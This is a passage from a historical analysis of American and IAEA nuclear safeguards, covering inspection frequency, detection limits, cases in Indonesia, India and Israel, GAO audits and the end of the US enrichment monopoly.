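The Canadians largely dismissed their own calculation. They argued that even one secret bomb was unacceptable and that no inspection system could rule it out. In their view, safeguards should instead make it unlikely that a government could cheat for long without being caught, and suppliers should refuse material to any country whose good faith they seriously doubted. They also thought that a government that was set on having weapons but had no uncontrolled plants of its own was more likely to seize its reactors and fuel openly, which inspectors could not have prevented, than to steal from them.

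The Canadians recommended audits and spot checks, partly because these were cheap and inoffensive. Travel would cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year, and officials could do the inspections alongside their ordinary work. The Canadian Mission to the IAEA argued that buyers would resent a stricter system and would escape it once other suppliers offered uranium without conditions. The recommendation was reasonable when most customers had one small reactor, but in a country with a CANDU, the system might miss one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year.

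Officials from Australia, Canada, South Africa, Britain and the United States took a similar view when they met in London early in 1959. According to *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), they agreed that the aim was "not to achieve a foolproof safeguards system" but to gain time, in the hope that the Soviet Union and the West would eventually agree on disarmament, perhaps with controls on all production of bomb material. By that standard, a system that forced a government to divert material slowly over years was useful, even if it eventually failed.

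### The 200-gram rule

The five governments also discussed how often inspectors should visit. The minimum they would accept was one visit a year for a reactor producing less than 10,000 kilowatts of heat, three for one producing up to 40,000, and six for one producing up to 100,000. They saw no need for resident inspectors below 100,000 kilowatts. Where possible, visits were to coincide with refueling, when a dishonest operator would have the best opportunity to remove fuel.

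In February 1960 an IAEA working group proposed basing the frequency of inspections on measurement instead (IAEA, *Safeguards Against Diversion*, 1960). The proposal would have limited the time between inspections so that the errors building up in a reactor's accounts could not exceed a set amount. The group left the amount blank because its members could not agree. The United States, Britain, France and India supported 0.2 kilograms, although India opposed much of the rest of the system. Brazil agreed that a figure could be set but did not back that one, and Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union did not think one could be set on technical grounds.

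The Board adopted 0.2 kilograms in January 1961. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) allowed at most one routine inspection of a reactor that used or could make more than 1 and up to 5 kilograms of plutonium or fully enriched uranium a year. It allowed one more inspection for each further 5 kilograms, up to six for 25 to 30 kilograms. Since 0.2 kilograms is 4 percent of 5 kilograms, the drafters seem to have expected inspectors to measure a reactor's output to within about 4 percent, which was slightly more accurate than the Canadians thought traveling inspectors could be.

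The IAEA gave less weight to less enriched uranium by multiplying the uranium's weight by the square of its enrichment, expressed as a fraction. Israel's original allowance of 30 kilograms at 20 percent counted as 30 × 0.2², or 1.2 kilograms, which allowed one inspection a year. The same amount of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment would have counted as 5.4 kilograms and allowed two a year.

By 1965 the AEC was using the IAEA's criteria to plan its own inspections. Its staff said that, under this approach, inspections should be frequent enough to detect a diversion of 200 grams between visits. This overstated what the inspections could detect, because 200 grams was one standard deviation of the measurement in the IAEA's rules. Even with no diversion, about one reading in three would be off by more than that by chance.

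Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when the accounts are short by at least 0.4 kilograms, so that they falsely accuse an honest government in about two of every hundred inspections. A government that took 0.2 kilograms would then have about a one in six chance of setting off the alarm. It would have to take about 0.7 kilograms for that chance to reach 95 percent.

Small thefts are easier to detect when they continue. A government that took 0.2 kilograms before each of six visits a year would have 6 kilograms after five years. If the measurement errors were random, they would partly cancel and total only about 1.1 kilograms over the 30 visits, so anyone who added up the results would easily notice the missing 6 kilograms. But if a power meter always read 4 percent low, the errors would add up to 6 kilograms and hide the whole theft. A dishonest operator could set the meter that way on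 purpose.

The 1961 inspection scale ended at 30 kilograms a year. Extended at the same rate, it would have required at least 20 inspections a year at Yankee, so resident inspectors were more practical. When the IAEA extended its rules to large reactors in 1964, it could require up to twelve routine reports a year from each, and its members soon accepted that some of these reactors would need resident inspectors.

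### False books and undeclared uranium

The AEC's staff thought that records within one country were more useful for helping inspectors decide where to look than for controlling the material, because a government that was diverting material would presumably falsify them.

Forging a convincing report would still have taken a lot of work. The Canadians proposed that each report list every fuel element by serial number, with its position in the reactor, the power it had generated and its calculated plutonium content. Inspectors would check randomly chosen entries against the country's own records and the material itself, and accept the whole report if those entries were correct.

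The value of such spot checks depends on how many items the inspector checks. If a report lists 200 fuel elements and five entries are false, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 41 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. Checking 100 raises the chance to 97 percent. These figures assume that the inspector can recognize a false entry, which is difficult if the fuel is highly radioactive.

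Inspectors could also check the accounts against physical measurements. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. If an operator claimed to have left fuel in the reactor for a year but had taken it out after a few weeks to get better bomb material, the plutonium would contain too little plutonium-240. The Canadians suggested measuring the dissolved fuel's plutonium-240 content and comparing its uranium isotopes with the reported power. They also suggested putting radiation monitors inside the reactor to measure its total output.

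The AEC's staff considered controls essential at every step of the fuel cycle, partly because the records from each step can be checked against the others. A fuel plant's shipments should match the reactor's receipts, and the fuel leaving the reactor should match what the reprocessing plant measures. A government that runs all three steps can make the records match, so inspectors need to take their own measurements at one of the steps.

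Even perfect accounts would not reveal uranium that had never been entered in them. If a government secretly used its own uranium to make plutonium in an American-supplied reactor, the material balance would still come out at zero. The IAEA now treats this misuse of a declared plant as a violation distinct from diversion and looks for it separately.

A small reactor could make only a little plutonium. If India's 40,000-kilowatt reactor made 9 kilograms a year, as NRX did, an equally efficient 5,000-kilowatt reactor would make about 1.1 kilograms a year. The real figure would have been much lower, because a research reactor needs most of its neutrons to keep running. A government would have had to hide the work for at least five years to get enough plutonium for a bomb. A large power reactor has many more neutrons, so inspectors there needed to know everything that went in and came out.

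### Instruments the operator controlled

The AEC's staff had considered replacing some inspectors with instruments. If a power meter could show how much plutonium a reactor had made, inspectors could compare that figure with the amount that arrived at the reprocessing plant, and would not have to watch the reactor so closely. But the operator could falsify the readings, and even genuine readings gave only a rough estimate of the plutonium produced.

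The AEC had found it difficult to make the meters tamper-proof, and even tamper-proof meters could have given false readings, because the operator controlled the space around them. For example, an operator could lower a neutron counter's reading without opening the box by placing a sheet of neutron-absorbing material in front of the counter.

The staff were more hopeful about instruments that only had to record an event, such as the removal of the reactor's lid. Measurement error matters much less for such devices. The IAEA developed this approach with seals and cameras, although it still lists tampering with them as one way to hide a diversion.

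### Evidence that would settle the question

There is little direct evidence of how large a diversion American inspectors would have noticed. Fasick said in 1976 that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to prove how far safeguards achieved their aims. American and IAEA officials generally conceded to GAO that a country could evade IAEA safeguards if it accepted the expense, the trouble and the risk of detection. They did not say how large that risk was. According to Sharpe, the IAEA had not yet specified in numbers what its inspections should achieve as late as 1969.

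The best test would have been a blind trial, in which an operator working with the AEC removed a known number of fuel elements, or altered the books, without telling the inspectors. Repeating this with different amounts would have shown how often they noticed. The United States could have tried it at Yankee or, by 1969, at a commercial reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, since IAEA inspectors were already visiting both. Sharpe led an 18-member IAEA team at West Valley when the agency's whole safeguards department had 34 professional staff. The AEC cited studies of disarmament controls, rather than trials of this kind, for its own best estimate of 2 or 3 percent.

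Old records could partly answer this question. The AEC's inspectors recorded the differences between each country's reports and the AEC's own figures, and its reprocessing plants later measured the uranium in much of the returned fuel. Comparing the inspectors' records with these measurements would show how accurate the foreign accounts were, and so how much a government could have hidden within the ordinary errors. For example, if the reports for a hundred batches of fuel were usually within 1 percent of the measurements, the Canadian estimate of 25 percent for a records audit would seem far too pessimistic, at least for honest governments.

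To judge how well inspectors would have detected cheating, historians would need records from a government that tried to divert safeguarded American material, showing how it hid the attempt. Even then, the case would probably involve a research reactor, which was the easiest kind of plant to check.

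## Did the United States use its inspection rights?

American inspectors carried out about 1,000 inspections in 28 countries from 1959 to 1976, or nearly 60 a year, according to GAO's *Assessment of U.S. and International Controls* (1976). State Department officials had privately given up on American inspection in 1960, but the AEC seems to have used its most basic right, to visit, fairly steadily. It used its other rights much less. Its agreements did not cover the two reactors that most needed inspecting, one in India and one in Israel.

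### How many inspections, and where

GAO's total leaves out the earliest visits. AEC teams had already inspected six reactors by 1958. GAO put the details in a separate confidential report. The public digest does not include counts by year or country, or the number of inspectors.

The AEC made 52 inspections in five countries in 1969, according to Ozga. That is close to the annual average, although many partners had moved inspection to the IAEA by then. The AEC visited each remaining country an average of about ten times that year, probably because these countries had larger programs. India was probably one of the five, since its Tarapur power station began commercial operation that year and American inspectors covered it until 1971.

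The inspections needed few people. If two inspectors spent a week on each inspection and another week preparing for it and writing it up, 52 inspections would take 208 working weeks, or between four and five people's time for a year. In their 1965 paper for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the AEC's staff wrote that the number of inspectors would have to increase "many fold" as nuclear power spread.

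Under the IAEA criteria that the AEC had adopted, one or two visits a year were enough for a country with one small reactor. The IAEA was inspecting American reactors at a similar rate. By May 1965 it had made 23 inspections at five reactors, including seven at a research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

Congress often seemed more interested in whether the foreign reactors were busy than in whether fuel was missing. At the July 1965 hearing on Brazil, Holifield asked how many students used the reactor and whether it ran around the clock. He had some reason to ask, since Senator Gore said that summer that some developing countries had run their reactors briefly and then shut them down. The AEC responded by pairing foreign laboratories with American ones, starting with Brookhaven and the Turkish center near Istanbul. The visiting scientists probably learned more about how a reactor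 was running than an inspector could in a few days, but they were there to plan experiments and had no duty to count the fuel.

By the end of 1975 American inspection had almost disappeared. GAO's figures show who was safeguarding the plutonium and enriched uranium that the United States had supplied:

| Who applied safeguards | Plutonium (kg) | Enriched uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 378 |
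| Euratom | 1,060 | 2,323,662 |
| IAEA | 652 | 2,721,648 |
| Only the country holding the material | 602 | 202,084 |

Nearly all the material in the last row was in Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. The rest was 16 kilograms of enriched uranium in Uruguay and less than a kilogram of material in Iraq.

### Indonesia in 1965

American inspection faced its hardest political test in Indonesia, which had a 250-kilowatt American research reactor at Bandung with about 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in its fuel. In January 1965, the month President Sukarno took Indonesia out of the United Nations, an AEC inspector visited and accounted for all the fuel. When Gore heard in April how well the Indonesians had received the inspector, he suggested that the AEC should perhaps take charge of diplomatic relations with Indonesia.

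Gore was less satisfied about what would happen next, and asked what chance the United States had of recovering the uranium and how a break in diplomatic relations would affect the agreement. Seaborg replied that "the highest councils in Government" were studying the question. A break would probably have ended the inspections, because the AEC arranged them through the American embassy. Recovering the uranium without Indonesian help would have been even harder than inspecting it.

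When Sukarno announced that July that Indonesia would build an atomic bomb, the American fuel was not enough for one. At 20 percent enrichment, its 3 kilograms of uranium-235 was contained in 15 kilograms of uranium, about half of what Hafstad's formula required for a one-kiloton weapon. The change of government that followed did more to settle Gore's question than any right in the agreement. The army pushed Sukarno aside over the next two years, and the new government agreed in 1967 to transfer inspection to the IAEA.

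### When an agreement lapsed

An agreement could also run out while American fuel was still in the reactor, as Israel's and Brazil's both did in 1965. On July 27, only six days before Brazil's agreement expired, John Hall, who ran the AEC's international activities, learned from the American embassy that the Brazilian Congress would have to approve the new one. Brazil's ambassador sent a note that day to keep the old safeguards in force, and the State Department acknowledged it on August 5, three days after the agreement expired.

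John Conway, the Joint Committee's executive director, saw a legal problem in letting Brazil keep the fuel under the old safeguards. The old agreement required Brazil to return the fuel when the agreement expired, so the United States was setting aside its right to recover the material in order to preserve its right to inspect it. Joseph Hennessey, the AEC's general counsel, replied that nobody could ship highly radioactive fuel immediately, so the agreement had to allow a reasonable time. He said it was up to the two parties to decide what was reasonable, which gave Brazil a say in how long it could keep the fuel.

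Hennessey also pointed out that Brazil only leased its fuel, and that the lease itself required the fuel's return. This was better protection than an exchange of notes, but the new agreements with Brazil and South Korea let the AEC "transfer" fuel, which could mean selling it. If the agreement with a country that owned its fuel lapsed, the United States would have no lease to rely on.

The Brazilian gap did little harm, because the reactor made at most a few grams of plutonium a year. The legal uncertainty about expired agreements lasted much longer. In December 1975, eight countries whose agreements had expired still held small amounts of American enriched uranium or plutonium. American officials told GAO that US safeguards rights continued indefinitely, but the agreements did not say so, and GAO thought a foreign government could argue that the rights had expired too. The United States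 had been worried enough about this to exchange notes with Greece in July 1974. International inspectors still covered the material in all eight countries, so the uncertainty affected only the United States' fallback right to inspect.

### Rights in suspension

The transfer of inspection to the IAEA raised a similar question. The United States could in principle revive its suspended rights, but GAO found that the agreements used three different formulas to say when:

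- Some suspended American rights for as long as, and to the extent that, IAEA safeguards applied.
- Others suspended them for as long as the United States agreed that the IAEA was meeting the need.
- A third group suspended them for as long as the material stayed on the IAEA's inventory list.

The second formula gave the United States the most freedom because it made American judgment the test. Under the third, no American right would have revived even if the IAEA had neglected a reactor for years, as long as the fuel stayed on the agency's list. The United States had also committed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to use and support IAEA safeguards, which complicated any attempt to replace them.

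Politics was probably a greater obstacle than the wording. Officials told GAO that even a threat to reinstate American inspection would have major political repercussions, since it would amount to a public statement that the IAEA had failed. GAO asked the administration to give Congress a list, secret if necessary, of the circumstances in which it could or would act. The State Department replied that trying to identify such cases in advance could undermine other countries' confidence in the IAEA.

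Both sides had a point, since a published list would have publicized doubts about the IAEA, but without any list a partner had little reason to expect American inspectors to return. GAO did not think reviving bilateral inspection was a viable alternative to strengthening the IAEA. It was more concerned about new exports over which the United States kept no safeguards rights, such as the power reactors and enrichment services it had agreed in 1974 to supply to Mexico and Yugoslavia through the IAEA.

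### Heavy water for India's CIRUS reactor

The most consequential American export to India in the 1950s came with no inspection rights. In March 1956 the AEC agreed to sell India about 21 tons of heavy water for CIRUS, the Canadian-built reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. The reactor could not run without heavy water, and the "US" in its name stands for the United States.

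The AEC did not need an agreement for cooperation to sell India the heavy water, because heavy water is not special nuclear material. India promised in the contract to use it only for research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes. According to Ozga, the United States required no safeguards because no measures for heavy water existed at the time. Such measures existed three months later, when the United States signed a power agreement with the Netherlands that covered any plutonium made with American heavy water.

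Canada, which supplied half of the first load of fuel, had asked for safeguards on it. According to Ozga, India replied that its word was sufficient and hinted that it might turn to the Soviet Union. Canada also feared that France or Belgium would supply fuel without conditions, and it stopped pressing.

The United States had a second chance in 1963, when India wanted American reactors for Tarapur. American negotiators could have asked for IAEA safeguards on the heavy water as part of the deal. They did not get them, because the demand endangered the Tarapur agreement. The choice looked sensible in terms of plutonium, since Tarapur would make about 200 kilograms a year, an estimate scaled up from the Yankee plant, while CIRUS made roughly 9. But India did not need Tarapur, which was under inspection, to make a bomb, because CIRUS made enough plutonium for one every year without inspection.

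The lack of inspection also left the two governments to argue about what India's promise meant. The United States told India in 1970 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of the heavy-water contract. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion and denied breaking its word. Ozga cites a June 1976 statement by Senator Abraham Ribicoff publicizing the American heavy water in CIRUS.

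### The visits to Dimona

The United States had supplied nothing to the Dimona reactor and had no agreement covering it, yet American scientists visited it eight times between 1961 and 1969.

Americans visited Israel's Dimona reactor because American presidents asked. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned Israel's prime ministers that American support could suffer if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor, and he asked for two visits a year. Levi Eshkol, who became prime minister that June, agreed to regular visits, and Israel then allowed about one a year. Israel decided when the Americans came, how long they stayed and what they saw, and it insisted that these were visits and not inspections.

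The second visit to Dimona, in September 1962, was far from the AEC's normal procedure. Two AEC scientists had come to inspect the small American-supplied reactor at Nahal Soreq. On the way back from a trip to the Dead Sea, their Israeli host took them to Dimona, where they had about 40 minutes. At Nahal Soreq they could check fuel elements against US shipping records, but they had no such records for Dimona.

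The teams found no evidence of weapons work and did not find Dimona's plant for separating plutonium. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, said that the plant was several floors underground and that staff had hidden the lifts to it behind false walls when the Americans came. Israel is generally thought to have assembled its first crude weapons in the spring of 1967, within weeks of the sixth visit.

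Congress heard little of this in public. In April 1965 Representative Bates asked how many reactors Israel had. Kratzer described the one in the Negev as a test reactor of about 20,000 kilowatts at a research institution. He did not mention in the open hearing that an American team had been there in January.

Norway had a clearer inspection right at Dimona than the United States did. It had sold Israel the reactor's heavy water in 1959 under a contract that allowed Norwegian inspections, and it inspected the water once, in 1961, before the reactor started.

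### The later audits

After the IAEA took over, American auditors mostly asked whether the US government knew where its exports were and whether anyone was guarding them. The first question is about accounting, which is part of safeguards. The second is about physical security, meaning the guards, fences and alarms that protect material from thieves. GAO noted in 1976 that American bilateral inspections covered only accounting, so an inspector could find every fuel element in place without assessing how well the site was protected.

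GAO's 1982 and 1994 audits examined how the United States accounted for exported nuclear material. The 1994 report found that the central tracking system GAO had criticized in 1982 still could not show which facility held a given export or what condition the material was in. The system depended largely on reports from other governments, which generally did not have to tell the United States when they moved material between sites within their own borders.

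The 2011 audit found that American agencies could not fully account for exported material, because the agreements did not require systematic reports and the agencies had no policy of asking for them. Even the modest 1955 agreement with Israel had required an annual report to the AEC. By the time of the audit, countries reported to the IAEA instead, which treated the reports as confidential. The audit also found that American teams had made 55 visits to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010 to check physical security, and that the sites met the IAEA's security guidelines only about half the time.

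The 2015 finding about 11 unvisited sites concerns only physical security. IAEA or Euratom inspectors may well have counted the uranium at those sites in the meantime. GAO's evidence of weak guarding is more worrying than its evidence of poor tracking, because a second set of inspectors at least covered the accounting, while the IAEA had no authority to require a country to post guards.

### Why the lack of reported diversions proves little

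The United States never announced that a partner had diverted material under a bilateral agreement. This is reassuring only to the extent that inspectors were likely to notice a diversion. For example, if there was a 10 percent chance that a particular government had diverted something, and inspectors would have caught nine diversions out of ten, the lack of an announcement reduces that chance to about 1 percent. If they would have caught one in ten, it is still about 9 percent. At small research reactors, the detection rate was closer to nine in ten, but there was also little there worth diverting.

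A suspicious finding might not have become public, because the AEC could raise a discrepancy privately with its partner, and both governments would often have preferred that. In the mid-1970s GAO asked for an intelligence briefing on how well international safeguards were working. Officials declined because of the nature and source of the information, and offered to brief the congressional committee instead.

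Inspection may have deterred India and Israel from using inspected reactors for weapons, but both governments would probably have made the same choices without it. India took its plutonium from CIRUS and left the much larger amount at Tarapur alone. CIRUS was better suited to producing bomb material than Tarapur, a power station whose fuel stayed in the reactor for years. Israel used Dimona and, as far as anyone knows, not Nahal Soreq, which would have made hardly any plutonium.

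In 1982, South Korean scientists violated safeguards at an American-supplied research reactor in Seoul. They irradiated 2.5 kilograms of undeclared uranium and separated less than a gram of plutonium from it. By then the IAEA had taken over inspection from the United States. Its inspectors found traces of plutonium in samples from the site in the late 1990s, and South Korea admitted the experiment in 2004. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but the public record showed no violation at the reactor for more than 20 years.

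## How far did control rest on the enriched-uranium monopoly?

Until the early 1970s, foreign utilities that needed enriched uranium could buy it almost only from the United States. This dependence probably did more than any clause in the agreements to make buyers accept inspection. The monopoly was strongest in the mid-1960s, when the AEC was using short renewals of the agreements to push its partners toward IAEA safeguards. Most of the inspection was still in place in 1980, after the monopoly had ended.

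### Why buyers came to the United States

The United States had built three gaseous diffusion plants to make bomb material, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. In 1964 it stopped enriching uranium for weapons, which left it with far more capacity than its few nuclear power stations needed. Britain's plant at Capenhurst and France's at Pierrelatte were much smaller. Even in the mid-1970s they could supply little beyond domestic needs, according to GAO (1975), and the Soviet Union had only recently begun selling to the West. In 1967 there was no market for enrichment, according to *Uranium Enrichment Services Pricing*, a summary of a later GAO report.

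American reactors created the demand for enriched uranium. The usual American design, the light-water reactor, uses ordinary water to slow the neutrons and carry off the heat. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to keep the reaction going, so each buyer would need enriched fuel for decades. According to industry figures in Hylander's *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977), American companies won 85 percent of the world's reactor export orders through 1972.

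The price was attractive too. In August 1955 the AEC announced that it would charge $25 a gram for uranium-235 in 20 percent fuel. Israel's allowance of 6 kilograms was therefore worth $150,000. At the AEC's usual lease charge of 4 percent, it cost $6,000 a year, plus the value of the uranium-235 the reactor used up. In November 1956 the AEC cut the price to about $16 a gram. The six countries then forming Euratom had been studying a joint enrichment plant, but it could not have matched that price, and they did not build it.

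For power reactors, the AEC later charged by the separative work unit, a measure of enrichment effort. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity needs about 100,000 units a year, which cost about $2.6 million at the AEC's 1969 price of $26 a unit. The AEC could afford to sell cheaply because the weapons program had already paid for the enrichment plants.

The US government also lent buyers much of the money. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, authorized about $2.1 billion in loans for 42 foreign nuclear power projects between 1958 and 1974, according to GAO's *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975). In some fuel contracts with Euratom and India, the AEC let the buyer wait ten years before repaying any principal.

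### How refuelling tied a buyer to the conditions

A light-water reactor has to shut down about once a year so that workers can replace roughly a third of its fuel. The United States supplied fuel only under an agreement for cooperation, and by the 1970s a foreign customer's contract could not outlast that agreement. A government that wanted to drop the inspection clauses therefore had to find another source of fuel or prepare to close its power station.

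From 1969, customers could buy natural uranium wherever they liked and pay the AEC only to enrich it. The United States kept its control, because uranium from Canada or South Africa became subject to American conditions once an American plant had enriched it.

By a rough calculation, replacing a reactor's output with oil would have cost nearly thirty times as much as enriching its fuel. At the AEC's 1975 price of $42.10 a unit, enriching a year's fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost $4.2 million. A reactor running three quarters of the time would generate about 6.6 billion kilowatt-hours, so enrichment added only about 0.06 cents to the cost of each. An oil-fired station gets about 600 kilowatt-hours from a barrel and would have needed 11 million barrels to replace that output. The oil would have cost more than $120 million at the 1974 price of about $11 a barrel, compared with about $22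 million in 1970, when the price was near $2. The oil crisis therefore made a cutoff of enriched uranium several times more costly to buyers, which strengthened the threat but also gave them a much better reason to look for a second supplier.

This control was limited even at the height of the monopoly, because a cutoff took effect slowly and a buyer could prepare for one. A year's fuel for a large reactor contains about 26 tonnes of uranium, but the oxide pellets would fill only about three cubic meters, so a buyer willing to pay could easily store an extra year or two of supply.

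The AEC had also promised foreign customers the same charges and terms as American utilities, and "equitable access" to its plants, which officials understood to mean first come, first served. One reason for this policy, according to GAO's 1975 report, was the worry that favoring some buyers would make the United States look undependable. The promise probably helped sales, but it left the AEC little room to reward or punish a particular government. Its main opportunity to do so came when an agreement was up for renewal.

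The United States also wanted the sales. In fiscal year 1974, foreign customers paid $381 million of the $542 million that the AEC earned from enrichment, although $270 million of the foreign total was a special advance sale to Japan. Washington made its largest concession in 1958, when it had hardly any competitors, by giving up its own inspectors to win Euratom's program.

### Reactors that did not need American uranium

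A country could avoid enriched uranium by buying a reactor that ran on natural uranium, as Italy and Japan did from Britain and Spain did from France. These graphite reactors were very large for their output. Each reactor at Calder Hall, Britain's first nuclear power station, held about 120 tonnes of uranium and produced about 50,000 kilowatts, while Yankee, an American reactor that used enriched uranium, held about 20 tonnes and produced 185,000. The larger reactors cost more to build, which usually outweighed the savings on fuel.

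France had the strongest political reasons for avoiding American uranium, but in 1969 it abandoned its own natural-uranium reactor design and switched to light-water reactors. Its main reactor manufacturer, Framatome, built them under license from an American company. By June 1974 France was asking the AEC for fuel for eight reactors.

Canada's heavy-water reactor, which also ran on natural uranium but did not need to be quite as large, was a more lasting rival. Canada sold these reactors to India, Pakistan, Argentina and South Korea, and the State Department estimated in the mid-1970s that sales would be worth about $200 million a year. In 1968 Argentina also chose a West German heavy-water reactor over American designs, largely because it could fuel the reactor with its own uranium.

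The AEC staff's 1965 warning about competition over safeguards applied to the research reactor that Canada had supplied to India, but most of the later power reactors were subject to inspection. Argentina's German reactor freed it from dependence on American fuel, but Argentina still accepted IAEA inspectors there in 1972.

### The order book closes

In 1973 the AEC replaced its generous fuel contracts with stricter ones. Under the old contracts, the United States had promised to enrich all the uranium a particular reactor needed for up to 30 years. The buyer gave only non-binding estimates and could ask for more on 180 days' notice. Under the new contracts, the buyer had to sign eight years before the first delivery, make an advance payment, and pay for fixed quantities for at least ten years, whether or not it took them. The AEC wanted firm orders so that it could plan production, and it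 hoped private companies would build the next plant.

Utilities needing their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign contracts by June 30, 1974. In March, the AEC's Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest, but by the deadline they had sent 33 requests, 10 of them from West Germany. GAO could not fully explain the rush. The oil crisis had sped up several countries' nuclear plans, and buyers had learned that Urenco, a new British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, would reach its planned output two years late.

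The AEC could not meet the demand for enriched uranium. Its contracts already covered reactors totaling 273,000 megawatts, and pending requests for another 91,000 brought the total to 364,000. By changing how it ran its plants and using more natural uranium, it could supply reactors totaling about 320,000 megawatts. On June 9 it stopped signing long-term contracts while it decided what to do.

It made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Richard Nixon had promised them fuel. All four contracts, two of them with Iran, would lapse unless the buyer made a suitable agreement for cooperation. None of the three ever received an American power reactor.

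On August 6 the AEC announced how it would divide the remaining capacity. If it had strictly followed the order of application, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted, and Western Europe one of the 33 it wanted. The AEC moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. It offered the last 45 foreign applicants contracts that would take effect only if American regulators allowed reactors to use recycled plutonium, which would free some enrichment capacity. Three days before he left office, Nixon promised those applicants fuel in any case. In 1977 President Carter postponed plutonium recycling indefinitely.

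The United States took no new long-term enrichment orders for almost four years after August 1974. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford proposed helping private companies build new enrichment plants. The Energy Research and Development Administration told GAO that this was partly to keep American leadership as a supplier. Congress did not pass the plan. When the United States began taking orders again in July 1978, buyers had other suppliers to choose from.

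### The new sellers

The closure sped up a search for other suppliers that had already begun. Urenco dates from 1971, and in 1973 France organized Eurodif, a consortium that included Italy, Belgium and Spain and later Iran. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was selling enrichment to France, West Germany, Sweden and Britain at slightly lower prices and on more flexible terms than the AEC offered.

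GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) described these rivals' capacity and plans. The table's last column divides planned capacity by 100,000 units, about what a 1,000-megawatt reactor uses in a year.

| Seller | Capacity around 1980 (million units a year) | Planned capacity (million units a year) | Reactors the planned capacity could fuel |
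|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.4 | 29.5 by 1989 | 295 |
| Soviet Union | 3–4 on offer to the West | Not disclosed | 30–40 at the amount on offer |
| Eurodif | 2.2 | 10.8 by 1982 | 108 |
| Urenco | 0.5 | Up to 10 by 1990 | 100 |
| Japan | 0.05 | 5.5 by 1995 | 55 |

Eurodif kept to its plan, while Urenco and Japan grew much more slowly. Demand had also fallen, so buyers no longer needed all of this capacity. In fiscal year 1981 the Department of Energy planned to run its enrichment plants at 36 percent of capacity and expected to pay $43 million in penalties for electricity it had ordered but would not use. Its contracts covered about 71 percent of the enriched uranium that other non-communist countries needed in 1979, and it expected that share to fall to 43 percent by 1990.

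American reactor makers also lost market share. Hylander put their share of export orders at 42 percent in the three years after 1972. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found that their share stayed under half from 1974 to 1979, and that some foreign manufacturers had built their businesses on technology bought from American companies.

GAO's advice changed with the market. In its 1976 assessment, GAO said that enrichment sales had helped the United States obtain safeguards and urged it to keep as much of the foreign market as possible. In 1980, GAO called reliance on this leverage "an outdated and unrealistic idea", although it still wanted to link supply to a buyer's conduct.

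It also thought that the European plants might help, because a buyer with several possible suppliers would have less excuse to build its own enrichment plant, and several owners could watch one another. Iran complicated this argument. It had invested in Eurodif, but it canceled its purchases after the 1979 revolution and never received any enriched uranium from the company. Iranian officials have since cited the dispute as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

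### New conditions for old customers

In March 1976 Congress was considering limiting nuclear supply to countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or had accepted IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger objected that this would break the spirit of existing commitments, that other suppliers would probably not follow, and that buyers would turn to suppliers with looser controls. GAO replied that most major suppliers already belonged to the treaty, and that if even a few adopted the same rule, countries outside the treaty would have so few suppliers that they might reconsider staying out.

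The 1978 Act directed the President to renegotiate existing agreements to include the stricter conditions it set for new ones. In return, it promised partners a reliable supply of fuel. That offer would have been valuable in 1974, but with a surplus expected in the mid-1980s, it gave buyers little incentive. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) reported that most partners were reluctant to renegotiate.

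Some customers obtained a clause letting them cancel their contracts without charge if Congress added any new export conditions. The United States now risked losing these customers if it tightened its conditions, whereas in the 1960s buyers had risked losing their fuel if they rejected American conditions.

Euratom held out longest against the new terms on reprocessing, so the President had to exempt it every year for trade to continue. GAO suggested dropping this yearly decision, which it saw as a pointless irritant. A new agreement came into force only in 1996, and it gave the Europeans long-term advance approval to reprocess at listed plants. Japan's 1988 agreement had done much the same. The United States had won a formal right of consent but had largely given up deciding case by case.

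The United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur after India refused to extend inspection to all its nuclear plants. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, and the IAEA continued to inspect Tarapur.

### Common rules among suppliers

Suppliers responded to competition over safeguards by agreeing on minimum requirements. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met secretly in London. In January 1976 they notified one another of their intended export policies. Eight more countries had joined by October 1977, and the group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in February 1978. France's participation was especially useful because France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

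Members would require buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on what they imported, to promise not to use it in any explosive, including a "peaceful" one, and to give it adequate physical protection. Members would also show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A seller could then insist on inspection without fearing that a competitor in the group would win the order by offering to sell without it.

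The guidelines were not legally binding, and each government decided for itself what "restraint" meant. GAO complained in 1976 that the secrecy might push countries without nuclear industries toward self-sufficiency. American officials answered that a public, formal agreement could look like a cartel. Both risks were real, and publishing the guidelines without turning them into a treaty was a reasonable compromise.

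Two sales tested the rules early. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing plants, a deal worth up to $4 billion. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, though American officials thought Pakistan had no economic reason to want one. Both deals included IAEA safeguards, but these would not have stopped either buyer from acquiring the ability to make bomb material. Washington protested, and France and West Germany announced that they would sell no more such plants. West Germany still went ahead with its contract with Brazil, while France withdrew from the Pakistani one in 1978.

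### What survived the monopoly

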